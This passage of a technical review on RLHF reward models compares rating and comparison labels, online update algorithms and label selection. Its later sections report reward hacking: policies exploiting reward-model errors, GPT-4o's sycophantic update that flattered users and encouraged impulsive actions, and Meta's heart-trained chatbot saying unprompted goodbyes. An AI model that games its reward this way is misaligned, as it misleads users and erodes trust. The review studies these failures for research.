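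All three studies measured accuracy on pairs. This favors comparison models, which are trained to predict which of two responses is preferred, and it doesn't measure whether a quality predictor's scores are meaningful on their own. But all three studies share this bias, so it can't explain why they disagree. They did differ in how closely each test resembled the training data. Liu and colleagues' validation pairs came from the same annotation project as their training pairs, which should help a model that learns those annotators' choices, while RewardBench's labels come from many other sources.

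Some of those sources are language models. GPT-4 labelled three of the six subsets in Chat-Hard. Wang and colleagues' best model was within 2.2 points of a Skywork model on the subsets with human labels, but 10.8 to 19.2 points behind on those with GPT-4 labels, perhaps because the Skywork model's training data included GPT-4's judgements. Even so, the labels are mostly correct. Ahrabian and colleagues took 50 of the pairs that their best models most often got wrong, and the majority vote of three doctoral students matched RewardBench's label on 98% of them.

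RewardBench's 2024 scores are now mainly useful for comparing models within one study. The top models were already scoring close to the maximum by October 2024, and in 2025 Malik and colleagues replaced the benchmark with the harder RewardBench 2, on which models score about 20 points lower on average. None of the HelpSteer2 results in the table above come from RewardBench 2.

All three studies discarded ties, which put the comparison models at a disadvantage. In the HelpSteer2 data, filtering removed about a third of the pairs, while the regression models could still learn from the ratings of those responses. Such a loss matters more in a dataset of 10,000 pairs than in one of 182,000, so it may explain part of the difference between text and video. Only Liu and colleagues tested the effect of putting the ties back in.

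About three people labeled each item in both datasets, and no study varied that number. The datasets differed in how often each item was compared. Each HelpSteer2 response appears in exactly one pair, while each video appears in between three and four on average. This links the videos to one another and gives the comparison model several pairs from which to learn each video's relative quality. That could well have helped the comparison model in the video study, but nobody has tested this by removing pairs.

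Label quality affects scores. When Wang and colleagues put back the pairs on which annotators disagreed widely, the score of their best model before extrapolation fell from 93.7 to 92.7. When they also stopped selecting the three most similar annotations, it fell to 92.3. The total drop of 1.4 points is several times larger than the gap between their best regression and comparison models trained from scratch. Label quality can't explain the conflicting results on text, however, because Ahrabian and colleagues trained on the same cleaned labels.

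Model size doesn't explain the differing results either. At 2 billion parameters, models trained on comparisons performed better on video. At about the same size, models trained by regression on ratings performed better on text, by 5 points. At 70 billion parameters, the two performed equally well. In Ahrabian and colleagues' study, the gap widened as model size increased.

Tuning is therefore the most likely reason for the 13-point gap. Both text studies used the same labels, and the worst comparison models scored close to chance on pairs that should have been easy. Wang and colleagues also found that the starting point matters, since plain Bradley-Terry gained 1.2 points when it started from a model that already predicted helpfulness. Starting the 40 smaller models the same way, with several random seeds and equal numbers of updates, would show how much of the gap comes from the labels.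 Until then, the 70-billion-parameter result, which favours neither method, is the better guide for text.

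## Updating each model as new labels arrive

The experiments so far used reward models trained once, on a fixed set of labels. Developers who run RLHF for months keep collecting labels, because the policy starts to produce responses unlike those annotators have already judged. With each new batch, they can refit the reward model on all the labels or adjust the current model using only the new ones. For a linear head on frozen features, the adjustment can give exactly the same weights as a refit if the head is trained with squared error, but it is an approximation with the Bradley-Terry loss.

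### An exact update for ratings

Suppose a developer fits a linear head to a set of ratings by minimising the sum of squared errors plus a small penalty, $\lambda\|w\|^2$, on large weights. If one feature always equals 1, its weight serves as the intercept. The best weights are

$$w=A^{-1}b,\qquad A=\lambda I+\sum_i h_ih_i^\top,\qquad b=\sum_i s_ih_i,$$

where $h_i$ holds the features of response $i$ and $s_i$ is its rating. A new rating adds one term to each sum. Inverting $A$ again would take about $d^3$ operations for $d$ features, so an algorithm called *recursive least squares* updates the inverse, $M=A^{-1}$, directly. When a response with features $h$ gets the rating $s$, the update is

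$$k=\frac{Mh}{1+h^\top Mh},\qquad w\leftarrow w+k\,(s-w\cdot h),\qquad M\leftarrow M-k\,h^\top M.$$

The term in brackets is the error, the rating minus the current score. The vector $k$, called the gain, determines how much each weight changes for a given error.

For example, let the first feature be 1 if an answer is correct and the second be 1 if it includes an example. The weights start at zero, and $\lambda=1$. An annotator gives a 4 to a correct answer without an example, which makes the weights $(2,0)$ and leaves $M$ with 0.5 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The annotator then gives a 5 to a correct answer with an example. Its current score is 2, so the error is 3, and

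$$Mh=(0.5,\,1),\qquad k=\frac{(0.5,\,1)}{1+1.5}=(0.2,\,0.4),\qquad w=(2,0)+3\,(0.2,\,0.4)=(2.6,\,1.2).$$

A refit on both ratings gives the same result:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}w=\begin{pmatrix}9\\5\end{pmatrix}\quad\Rightarrow\quad w=(2.6,\,1.2).$$

The score of the answer with an example rises from 2 to 3.8. It stays below 5 because the penalty has a strong effect when there are only two labels. The second weight changes twice as much as the first, because the earlier rating gave information about correct answers but none about examples. An ordinary gradient step would have changed both weights equally.

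*Online Analytic Exemplar-Free Continual Learning with Large Models for Imbalanced Autonomous Driving* (2024) proves that the recursion also matches training from scratch when labels arrive in batches. *Analytic Subspace Routing* (2025) uses the recursion to predict which task an input belongs to from a language model's frozen features. Neither paper deals with reward models, but fitting a linear quality predictor on frozen features is the same mathematical problem.

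The matrix $M$ stays the same size however many ratings arrive. With 4,096 features, it has about 17 million entries and takes 67 megabytes, while the features of a million rated responses would take about 16 gigabytes. The order of the ratings doesn't affect the final weights, because $A$ and $b$ are sums. A developer who finds that an annotator was careless can also subtract that person's terms from the sums, if the features of those responses are still available.

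### Why Bradley-Terry has no exact update

A linear head trained on comparisons learns from the feature differences $z=h(x,y^+)-h(x,y^-)$. The matrix that corresponds to $A$ is the curvature of the loss,

$$\lambda I+\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_iz_i^\top,\qquad p_i=\sigma(w\cdot z_i).$$

In least squares, each response adds $hh^\top$ regardless of the current weights $w$, but in the pairwise model each comparison counts in proportion to $p_i(1-p_i)$, which changes whenever $w$ changes.

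Suppose a model has one feature, with a weight of 0, and two old comparisons in which that feature differs by 0.5 and by 2. Both comparisons have a factor of 0.25. If later labels raise the weight to 2, the score gaps become 1 and 4, and the factors fall to 0.197 and 0.018. A developer who had stored only the sum couldn't correct it, because the two terms shrank by different proportions. An exact update would need every old feature difference.

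Whether a model has an exact update depends on its loss. A quality predictor trained on thumbs up and thumbs down with cross-entropy lacks one, as does Bradley-Terry. The difference regression that Lee and colleagues studied has an exact update because it applies squared error to differences between numerical rewards.

*PASS-GLM* (Huggins, Adams and Broderick, 2017) replaces the log-likelihood of logistic regression with a polynomial, which allows a fixed-size summary of the data. With a quadratic, the summary consists of sums of the features and of their pairwise products, about 8.4 million numbers for 4,096 features. The next usable degree is 6, because the fourth-degree polynomial lets the likelihood grow without limit as the weights grow. A sixth-degree summary would need more than $10^{18}$ numbers.

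The logarithm of $\sigma(\Delta)$ is approximately $-\log 2+\Delta/2-\Delta^2/8$ near zero. Without a penalty on the weights, fitting with this quadratic is the same as least squares with the two possible choices coded as 1 and −1, up to a constant factor. The quadratic peaks at $\Delta=2$, so it penalises a gap of 4 even when the annotator chose the higher-scoring response. A polynomial fitted over a wider range peaks at a larger gap but has the same weakness. Even so, Huggins and colleagues found the quadratic competitive with standard methods on several datasets, including one with 40 million records of online advertising.

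### Elo as a single gradient step

The Elo system, which ranks chess players, solves the same problem by keeping only the current ratings. After each game, the winner gains points in proportion to the predicted chance that they would lose, and the loser loses the same number. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) identifies this update as a gradient step on the Bradley-Terry likelihood with a fixed learning rate. The earlier comparison, which raised A's score by 0.038 and lowered B's by the same amount, was therefore an Elo update.

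*Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) explains that, unlike a full fit, Elo takes just one step from the existing ratings and uses only the newest result. Arpad Elo originally used Thurstone's normal curve instead of the logistic one. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) shows that his update was not quite a gradient step for that curve, because it left out a factor that depends on the gap between the players' ratings.

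For a linear head, the equivalent update is

$$w\leftarrow w+\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)\,\big(h(x,y^+)-h(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. It stores only the $d$ weights. The drawback is that the hundred-thousandth label can move the weights as far as the first one did, so they keep fluctuating. In recursive least squares, the gain shrinks as evidence accumulates.

*Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) tested several step sizes on votes from Chatbot Arena. The largest removed bias from the predicted win rates fastest but had the highest loss. Step sizes that shrank over time gave smoother scores but removed the bias more slowly. The paper also proves that, as long as the ratings don't grow too fast, Elo's predicted win rates are right on average for every player who appears often enough. This holds even if an adversary chooses the results, which is useful for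 a system that runs for years, but the model can still mispredict individual games.

### One-pass updates for comparison models

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling*, come closer to a full refit. They keep a curvature matrix $H$, as recursive least squares does, but fix each comparison's factor at the time it arrives. The model then processes each comparison once and discards it. Let $c$ be 1 if the annotator chose the first response and 0 otherwise, and let $z$ be the first response's features minus the second's. The update has four steps:

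1. Calculate the predicted chance of the first response winning, $p=\sigma(w\cdot z)$, and the gradient $g=(p-c)\,z$.
2. Add the new comparison's curvature to the stored matrix: $\tilde H=H+\eta\,p(1-p)\,zz^\top$.
3. Set the weights to $w-\eta\tilde H^{-1}g$, and bring them back within a fixed maximum length if they exceed it.
4. Recalculate $p$ with the new weights, and add $p(1-p)\,zz^\top$ to $H$ permanently.

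These steps minimise a quadratic approximation of the new comparison's loss plus a quadratic that stands in for all the past losses,

$$\frac{1}{2\eta}\,(w'-w)^\top H\,(w'-w),$$

where $w'$ is the new weight vector. The second quadratic makes it costly to move the weights in directions about which past comparisons carried a lot of information.

The approximation can be close, as an example with one feature shows. Suppose the feature differs by 1 in every pair, $H$ starts at 1, $\eta=1$, and the response with more of the feature wins ten times in a row. The one-pass weight ends at 1.57, while a refit with the equivalent penalty gives 1.63. The one-pass weight is slightly low because the factors for the first comparisons stay as large as they were when the gap was close to zero.

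Refitting after the $t$-th label takes about $t\log t$ gradient calculations, because each pass covers all $t$ labels and a more accurate solution needs more passes. Refitting after every one of $T$ labels therefore takes time proportional to $T^2\log T$ and requires keeping all the data. The one-pass method takes time proportional to $T$ and uses a fixed amount of storage. The time saving is this large only if the developer needs an up-to-date model after every label. If the developer collects the whole dataset before training, a single fit takes about $T\log T$, so the one-pass method is faster only by a logarithmic factor.

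Li and colleagues also prove an error bound that grows more slowly with the range of the scores than Zhu and colleagues' bound does. The older bound may simply be looser, so this doesn't show that the one-pass method is more accurate than refitting.

The method reached a lower loss and higher accuracy than standard gradient training when tested on 4,096 features from the last layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 30,000 pairs, mostly from UltraFeedback. The table shows a second test on UltraFeedback, in which each method could use only 6,400 pairs, chosen either at random or to be informative.

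| Method | Llama accuracy | Llama training time | Qwen accuracy | Qwen training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, random pairs | 69.5% | 4,876 s | 67.4% | 4,653 s |
| Standard training, chosen pairs | 69.8% | 4,982 s | 67.3% | 4,701 s |
| One-pass, random pairs | 69.0% | 1,456 s | 66.8% | 1,312 s |
| One-pass, chosen pairs | 70.4% | 1,489 s | 67.1% | 1,325 s |

The one-pass method was about 3.4 times as fast as standard training, and its accuracy was within about one percentage point. The reported margins of error are 0.3 to 0.6 points, so most of the differences in accuracy mean little. Choosing the pairs gave a clear improvement only for the one-pass method on Llama.

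The tested algorithm also only approximates the one in the proofs. To reduce the computation per update from $d^2$ to $d$, the team estimated the matrix's effect from the current loss and an added penalty that grows during training, instead of storing the matrix. A matrix for 4,096 features would have fitted easily in memory, so testing the original algorithm on a frozen head seems feasible.

UltraFeedback's pairs come from GPT-4's ratings, so a test could compare the one-pass method with recursive least squares on the same responses. The published tests compare only methods that train on the pairs.

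### When the whole network changes

Recursive least squares is exact only while the features stay frozen. If training changes the network, it also changes $h(x,y)$ for every old response, so the stored matrix no longer matches the network's features. Quality predictors and comparison models then both rely on gradient steps. Fitting new labels this way can make the scores of responses not covered by those labels less accurate, a problem called *forgetting*.

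*Mathematics of Continual Learning* (2025) reviews proofs that single gradient steps are enough for a linear model if the labels contain no noise and the same kinds of example keep coming back. During RLHF, some kinds of example may disappear. For instance, once a policy stops giving rambling answers, annotators no longer see any, so the reward model gets no more training on them. The policy could then start rambling again without being penalised.

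*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this problem in a reward model that learns to prefer a teacher model's responses to the policy's. The researchers keep a limited pool of earlier comparisons and mix a fixed share of them into the reward model's training. The policy still trains only on its newest responses. The same remedy should work for ratings, since it only requires keeping some old data.

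Updating a reward model carelessly can be worse than not updating it. In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026), a reward model for reasoning problems was updated naively during reinforcement learning on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Its accuracy quickly fell towards chance, and the policy trained against it did worse than one trained against a frozen reward model. Two methods for balancing the updates each prevented the collapse, and using both worked best.

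The order of the updates can matter too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses one model to write critiques and another to predict a reward for each critique. In every round, the researchers first update the reward predictor on the data that has human feedback, then use it to score critiques for the rest. Updating the predictor first keeps it in line with the critiques the first model currently writes. Like a quality predictor, it gives each critique its own reward.

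Another approach changes the gradient instead of the data. *HPSv3++* (2026) extends a comparison-trained image reward model to pictures from newer generators. It removes the part of each new gradient that conflicts with a gradient representing what the model learned before. The method builds on *orthogonal gradient descent*, which, for linear models, allows only weight changes that leave every old prediction the same.

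In the example with two ratings, this would keep the first weight at 2 and change only the second. A full step would make the weights $(2,3)$, so the new answer would score 5 and the old one would stay at 2. Recursive least squares instead raised the old answer's score to 2.6, because the second rating was also evidence about correct answers. When human labels are noisy, protecting every old prediction also protects old errors. The weights also become harder to change as examples accumulate. *Mathematics of Continual Learning* notes that the features of past examples often end up covering every direction, after which the weights can't change at all. Developers avoid this by protecting only the most important directions, but they lose the guarantee against forgetting.

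The safest option is to refit the model periodically. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) use this as one baseline in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. After every 25,600 choices, they train a new reward model from the original starting weights on all the choices so far. With 200,000 choices, this takes about eight refits, which together process between four and five times as many choices as a single pass over the data. They report that more frequent refits improve the policy further but soon require too much compute.

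### What keeps the scale in place

A developer who updates a quality predictor expects a score of 4 to mean the same thing next month, and training on new ratings helps ensure that it does. If an update raises every score by half a point, the predictor is off by half a point on the next ratings, and training on them brings the scores back down.

However, the scores shift when annotators' standards change. Suppose annotators become stricter by half a point over a year. Recursive least squares gives every rating equal weight, so once there are as many new ratings as old ones, scores for similar responses fall by about a quarter of a point and match neither the old standard nor the new one.

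A common remedy is to multiply $A$ and $b$ by a number slightly below 1 before adding each new rating. With a factor of 0.999, a rating counts half as much after about 700 more have arrived, so the model follows the current standard. But a feature that rarely appears can lose nearly all its evidence between appearances, and a single noisy rating may then change its weight a lot.

Developers have to detect drift before they can adjust for it. The average rating could fall because annotators have become stricter, the prompts are harder or the policy is worse. Having annotators regularly rate the same set of old responses would distinguish the first cause from the other two, because the prompts and responses stay the same.

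Comparisons avoid this kind of drift because an annotator's strictness affects both responses equally. But people's preferences can also change, for example if they come to like shorter answers. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes a study that gives older preference data exponentially less weight. In theory, the method limited the loss from changing preferences, and it also worked in fine-tuning experiments where ordinary direct preference optimisation got worse.

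With a comparison model, the overall level of the scores can move between versions, because the labels don't fix the prompt offset and ordinary training steps can change it as a side effect. In the two-feature example, suppose a correct answer with an example beats a correct answer without one, and the update raises the weight on examples by 0.5. If another prompt asks for an example and all its responses contain one, all their scores rise by 0.5. No later comparison between those responses will reverse the change.

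Updating a comparison model can shift all its scores by a constant, so a cutoff set for one version may be wrong for the next, and a higher average reward doesn't show that the policy has improved. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* advises developers to track the distribution of scores during training, since a shift may mean that the policy has moved away from the reward model's training data. If a comparison model is also being updated, the shift may come only from this constant. Scoring a fixed set of responses with both versions helps to distinguish these two causes.

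An update can also change the size of the gaps between scores. Doubling every gap has the same effect on the policy as halving the KL weight $\beta$, so the policy moves further from its starting point even though the settings are the same. Rescaling each version's scores to the same spread on a fixed set of responses prevents this. Training on ratings limits the problem because predictions far outside the rating scale produce large errors.

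Annotators may also compare the old policy's responses only with each other in one round, and the new policy's only with each other in the next. No label then directly shows how much better the new responses are, so the reward model has to infer this from features that the two sets share. Including some pairs with one response from each policy provides the missing information, but such pairs aren't needed with ratings.

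### Choosing what to label next

A model that updates quickly can also help choose the next labels. In recursive least squares, $h^\top Mh$ measures the uncertainty in a response's score relative to the noise variance of a single rating. After the two ratings in the earlier example, it is 0.4 for a correct answer that doesn't include an example and 0.6 for a correct answer that does. A developer who wanted to reduce the largest uncertainty would therefore collect another rating of the second kind of answer.

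This rule can waste labels if the aim is to train a policy. All responses to an unusual type of prompt may have uncertain scores because the typical rating for that type is uncertain. More ratings would resolve this without showing which response is better. It makes more sense to rate the responses that would most reduce the uncertainty in the difference between two responses' scores, $z^\top Mz$. With frozen features, neither uncertainty depends on the ratings themselves, so a developer could plan all the labels in advance.

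In a comparison model, the value of a label also depends on the current scores, through the factor $p(1-p)$. The theoretical method of Li and colleagues chooses the pair with the largest $z^\top H^{-1}z$, which is the pair whose difference past comparisons give the least information about. In their experiments, they instead sampled several responses and compared those with the highest and lowest predicted scores. This takes much less computation, but it measures the predicted gap rather than the uncertainty.

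When ordinary users provide the labels, both responses also need to be good. In that case, the theoretical method picks the highest-scoring response first, then a second one that scores well but differs from the first in ways the model is uncertain about. In a simulation with UltraFeedback split into 20 successive parts, the practical version of this rule earned more reward than choosing at random, taking the best two, or pairing the best with the worst.

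A different approach encourages the policy to produce unfamiliar responses by adding a bonus to the reward model's training objective. Li, Oh and Li (2025) prove in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that earlier bonuses can fail to do this. With the usual KL penalty, they lead to the same policies as no bonus. With several other penalties, they favour responses that the starting policy already writes often. The paper proposes a bonus that favours responses the starting policy rarely writes. The method still refits the reward model on a growing set of comparisons in each round.

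### Updating after every 64 choices

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind provide the largest demonstration of incremental updating. They start with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that has not been through RLHF. For each of 64 prompts, the policy generates 16 responses, and the algorithm selects two for comparison. It then updates the reward model and the policy before the next 64 prompts. Unlike the one-pass method, it updates the whole reward model, using ordinary gradient steps on the Bradley-Terry loss.

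To choose a pair, the team adds 100 small networks to the reward model as alternative heads. The heads use the same features but start from different random weights, and each contains a fixed random part that helps keep their predictions from becoming identical. Together they add less than 5% to the model's size. Every head predicts the chance that the first response wins in each of the 120 possible pairs, and the algorithm picks the pair for which the heads' predictions vary most.

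The variance across the heads' predictions distinguishes two reasons for an average near 50%. If every head predicts 50%, they agree that the responses are about equally good, and the variance is zero. If half predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a label would show which heads are closer to the truth. For a prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, the least useful pair to label was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most useful was "positive" and "Neutral."

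The policy update also depends only on comparisons. For a pair of responses, the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of the first in proportion to

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)-\tfrac12+\epsilon.$$

The online algorithm processes each pair of responses in both orders. Without $\epsilon$, the two signals would add up to zero. The small positive $\epsilon$ gives both responses a slight upward push, called an affirmative nudge. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed, and the nudge prevented this without a lower learning rate. Because the formula uses only the gap between scores, drift in the offset shared by all responses to a prompt doesn't affect the policy.

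The team compared this with offline RLHF, in which the starting policy writes all the responses and the reward model is finished before policy training begins. They measured how often each trained policy's responses beat those of the starting policy. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the online algorithm matched offline RLHF with 200,000. Refitting every 25,600 choices and updating online with random pairs both beat offline RLHF too, but by less. Updating a policy directly from the choices, without a reward model, was not competitive.

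The paper's best-known figure, a 1,000-fold reduction in the number of choices needed, from a billion to a million, is an extrapolation. The team fitted a two-parameter curve to each method's win rates and extended both curves. The training set has 200,000 prompts with one choice each, so the curve for offline RLHF extends to a billion choices, 5,000 times as many as the experiment used. Small errors in the slope of that curve would greatly change the result.

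The tenfold saving was measured, but not all of it comes from better labels. The online algorithm trains the policy mainly on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, while the offline baseline uses random pairs. The baseline could also have trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses without extra labels.

The experiment used a simulated annotator instead of people. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback scored the two responses, and the Bradley-Terry formula turned the scores into a random choice. The choices therefore followed exactly the formula that the new reward model assumes, with no position bias or change in standards over time. The same simulator judged the final policies, so a policy that learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes would have looked better than it was.

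The experiment doesn't include a version with ratings either. A quality predictor could use the same design, with 100 heads that predict ratings and a rule that selects responses whose predicted differences vary most. Most of the saving might carry over, since fresh responses and well-chosen labels should help either model, so the tenfold figure isn't evidence that models trained on comparisons are easier to update than models trained on ratings.

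## Training a policy against each model, and models that use both labels

A policy trained against a reward model learns to write better responses but also to exploit the model's mistakes. *Over-optimisation* occurs when the policy's score keeps rising while the real quality of its responses falls. Many papers call this reward hacking.

Quality can still rise when a policy is trained against scores that contain errors. Suppose a response's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same variance. If a policy picks the highest-scoring of many responses, on average half of its gain in score comes from quality and half from error. Quality can fall if very large errors are more common than they would be under a normal distribution, or if the policy starts writing responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

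Detecting this requires a second measure of quality. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, use a larger "gold" reward model in place of people. In best-of-n sampling, the policy's distance from its starting point is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, so raising $n$ from 1 to 405 increases the distance from 0 to 5. They also train policies with PPO and no KL penalty, which makes over-optimisation more likely. When they did this against a 2-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model, the gold score rose slowly and then fell, while the reward model's own score kept rising.

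### Policies trained against both kinds of model

In theory, either kind of label could make over-optimisation worse. Bradley-Terry scores have no ceiling, so a policy can keep earning reward by exaggerating whatever people preferred. The predicted probability of a thumbs up can't exceed 1, so a policy gains little by pushing a response from 0.98 to 0.99. However, a quality predictor can wrongly attribute an effect of the prompt to the response, and a policy can exploit that error.

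Experiments that train policies against each kind of model are hard to find, and the ones described here don't show which kind a policy over-optimises first. Christiano and colleagues trained agents against each kind, and Lee and colleagues picked the best of 1,000 responses using reward models trained with each loss, but the labels in those tests didn't come from people.

Bansal and colleagues used two reward models for best-of-n sampling from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. One was trained on GPT-3.5's ratings and the other on its comparisons. The table shows how many percentage points each added to Alpaca's win rate against a reference model, as judged by humans.

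| How people judged the responses | Policy using the ratings model | Policy using the comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing them | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| By rating them | 5 | 4 |

The comparison model did much better when people compared responses, but the two models were about level when people rated them, so its advantage depends on how people will judge the policy. The comparison model was also trained on nearly twice as many labels, though both sets of labels covered the same pool of responses.

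An older translation study, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), favours ratings. In it, 16 students rated 800 translations from 1 to 5, and 14 students compared the same translations in 400 pairs. Agreement was almost the same for ratings and comparisons (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23 and 0.24, respectively). Standardising each person's ratings to remove differences in leniency raised agreement on ratings to 0.28. The regression model, trained on ratings, gave scores that matched a measure of translation errors better than those of the Bradley-Terry model, trained on comparisons. Training the translation system against the regression model improved it by more than 1 point on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a human translation.

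Careful labelling seems to have mattered more than the format of the labels. In an earlier project, some of the same researchers tried to learn from 148,000 ratings that shoppers gave to translated product titles on a five-star scale. That failed, and they suspected the ratings were unreliable.

### Meta's predictor of love reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented policy trained on user reactions. Meta trained it using the heart emoji that people can attach to messages from the Meta AI chatbot. The researchers chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be active in their second week. A rise of 10 percentage points in the share of messages with a heart went with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This correlation doesn't show that hearts,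 or the messages that get them, make people stay.

Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, but the team built a training set of a million messages in which 10% had one. They used cross-entropy to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, P[Love], to predict the reaction from the message and up to ten turns of conversation. P[Love] is a quality predictor in the sense used here, although it predicts a narrow kind of quality. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher 85% of the time. Across ten versions of the chatbot that the team had not trained on P[Love], its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave.

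The team then trained three 70-billion-parameter policies, each on three rewards at once. The helpfulness and safety rewards came from comparison models and had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The third reward, P[Love], had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the policy. Each reward had its own set of prompts. For each prompt, the policy generated four responses and was trained on the best one, with a KL penalty. In a live test, each user talked to one of the three policies, and each policy received at least a million prompts.

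| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses on the safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

A 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller gain runs from about 1% to 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person can send many.

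Han and colleagues describe the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little for a Bradley-Terry score, which has no natural zero. The difference between scores is more informative, since a drop of 0.25 corresponds to people preferring the original policy's response about 56% of the time.

The policies became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Both policies trained on P[Love] asked about half as many follow-up questions. The policy with a weight of 0.3 sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who hadn't asked to leave. Response length hardly changed.

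Whether this counts as over-optimisation depends on whether the measure is hearts or helpfulness. P[Love] correctly predicted that users would give more hearts, and they gave more at the higher weight than at the lower one. Helpfulness fell because hearts are a poor measure of it. The team limited the problem by trying several weights. It also suggests rewarding predicted hearts only when a response's helpfulness score is high, so that a policy can't gain hearts at the expense of helpfulness.

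### The GPT-4o sycophancy episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

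According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had already acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published earlier that week, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

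An extra reward can make training encourage flattery even if the main reward is as accurate as before. Suppose a more flattering style lowers the main reward by 0.2 and raises the thumbs-up reward by 0.5. If the main reward has a weight of 1 and the thumbs-up reward has a weight of 0.3, the total falls by 0.05, so training discourages flattery. If the thumbs-up weight is 0.5 instead, the total rises by 0.05, so training encourages it.

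OpenAI's usual tests did not detect the sycophancy. Its automatic evaluations and a live test with a small share of users both gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because users seemed to like it.

The episode is weaker evidence about thumbs-up data than people often assume. OpenAI doesn't say how it turned the thumbs into a reward or how much weight that reward had. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and it gives no results for an update without the thumbs-up reward. OpenAI's conclusion that user feedback probably amplified the shift is plausible, but the company called this an early assessment.

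### How much the single-response format explains

Most of the side effects in both cases come from who gave the labels and when. People give hearts to warm messages, and P[Love] was poor at separating true statements from false ones. Users also rarely reward a refusal, even a correct one, so P[Love] penalised some valid refusals. The same users would probably favour warmth and agreement when choosing between two responses. OpenAI's live tests measure side-by-side preferences as well as thumbs, and the results looked favourable, though the company doesn't report the two measures separately. Annotators who check facts against written guidelines can rate responses one at a time without rewarding flattery.

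The format probably did contribute to the goodbyes. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, and users often gave hearts as they left. Suppose that messages at the end of a conversation get hearts at twice the average rate, whether or not they contain "bye", and that "bye" appears only there. The word would then be associated with hearts without causing any of them. P[Love] takes the conversation as input, so it could learn that the timing matters rather than the word. But if the training data contain hardly any badly timed goodbyes, little would correct a model that scores messages higher for containing "bye".

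Two responses to the same message share its timing, so a comparison removes this error. But a comparison model would learn to penalise early goodbyes only if some of its pairs included them, and the original policy rarely wrote them. New labels on the updated policy's responses would help either model.

Han and colleagues also tested how the label format alone affects accuracy. They took Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, kept one response from each pair at random, and labelled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A classifier trained on these single responses was only 3 points less accurate on held-out pairs than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full pairs, and the difference became marginal with more than 100,000 training examples. The labels came from paid annotators, so the test excludes any effects specific to user feedback. It suggests that the format alone only slightly reduces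 a model's ability to rank responses.

### ArmoRM: ratings first, then comparisons

Meta combined the two kinds of label by adding up separate reward models. ArmoRM, from Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, combines them inside one. The team built it in four steps:

1. Take the network from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model that already learned from comparisons, and freeze it.
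2. Fit a linear regression from its features to human and AI ratings of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity.
3. Subtract a multiple of the predicted verbosity from each attribute's score, chosen so that the result no longer correlates with verbosity on UltraFeedback.
4. Train a small network, called the gate, to choose a weight for each attribute from the features of the prompt. The gate learns from comparisons with the Bradley-Terry loss, while everything else stays frozen.

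The final score is

$$R(x,y)=\sum_i g_i(x)\,\big(r_i(x,y)-\lambda_i\,r_{\mathrm{verbosity}}(x,y)\big),$$

where $r_i$ is the predicted rating for attribute $i$, $\lambda_i$ is the multiple from step 3, and the weights $g_i(x)$ are never negative and add up to 1.

With the gate, the same ratings can produce different rankings for different prompts. Suppose response A scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and response B scores 0.3 and 0.9. On a cooking question, the gate might give helpfulness a weight of 0.8 and safety 0.2, so A wins by 0.76 to 0.42. On a question about explosives, it might use 0.3 and 0.7, so B wins by 0.72 to 0.41. A developer can inspect the weights to see why a response won. Annotators don't have to specify how much safety matters for each prompt, because the gate learns this from their choices between responses.

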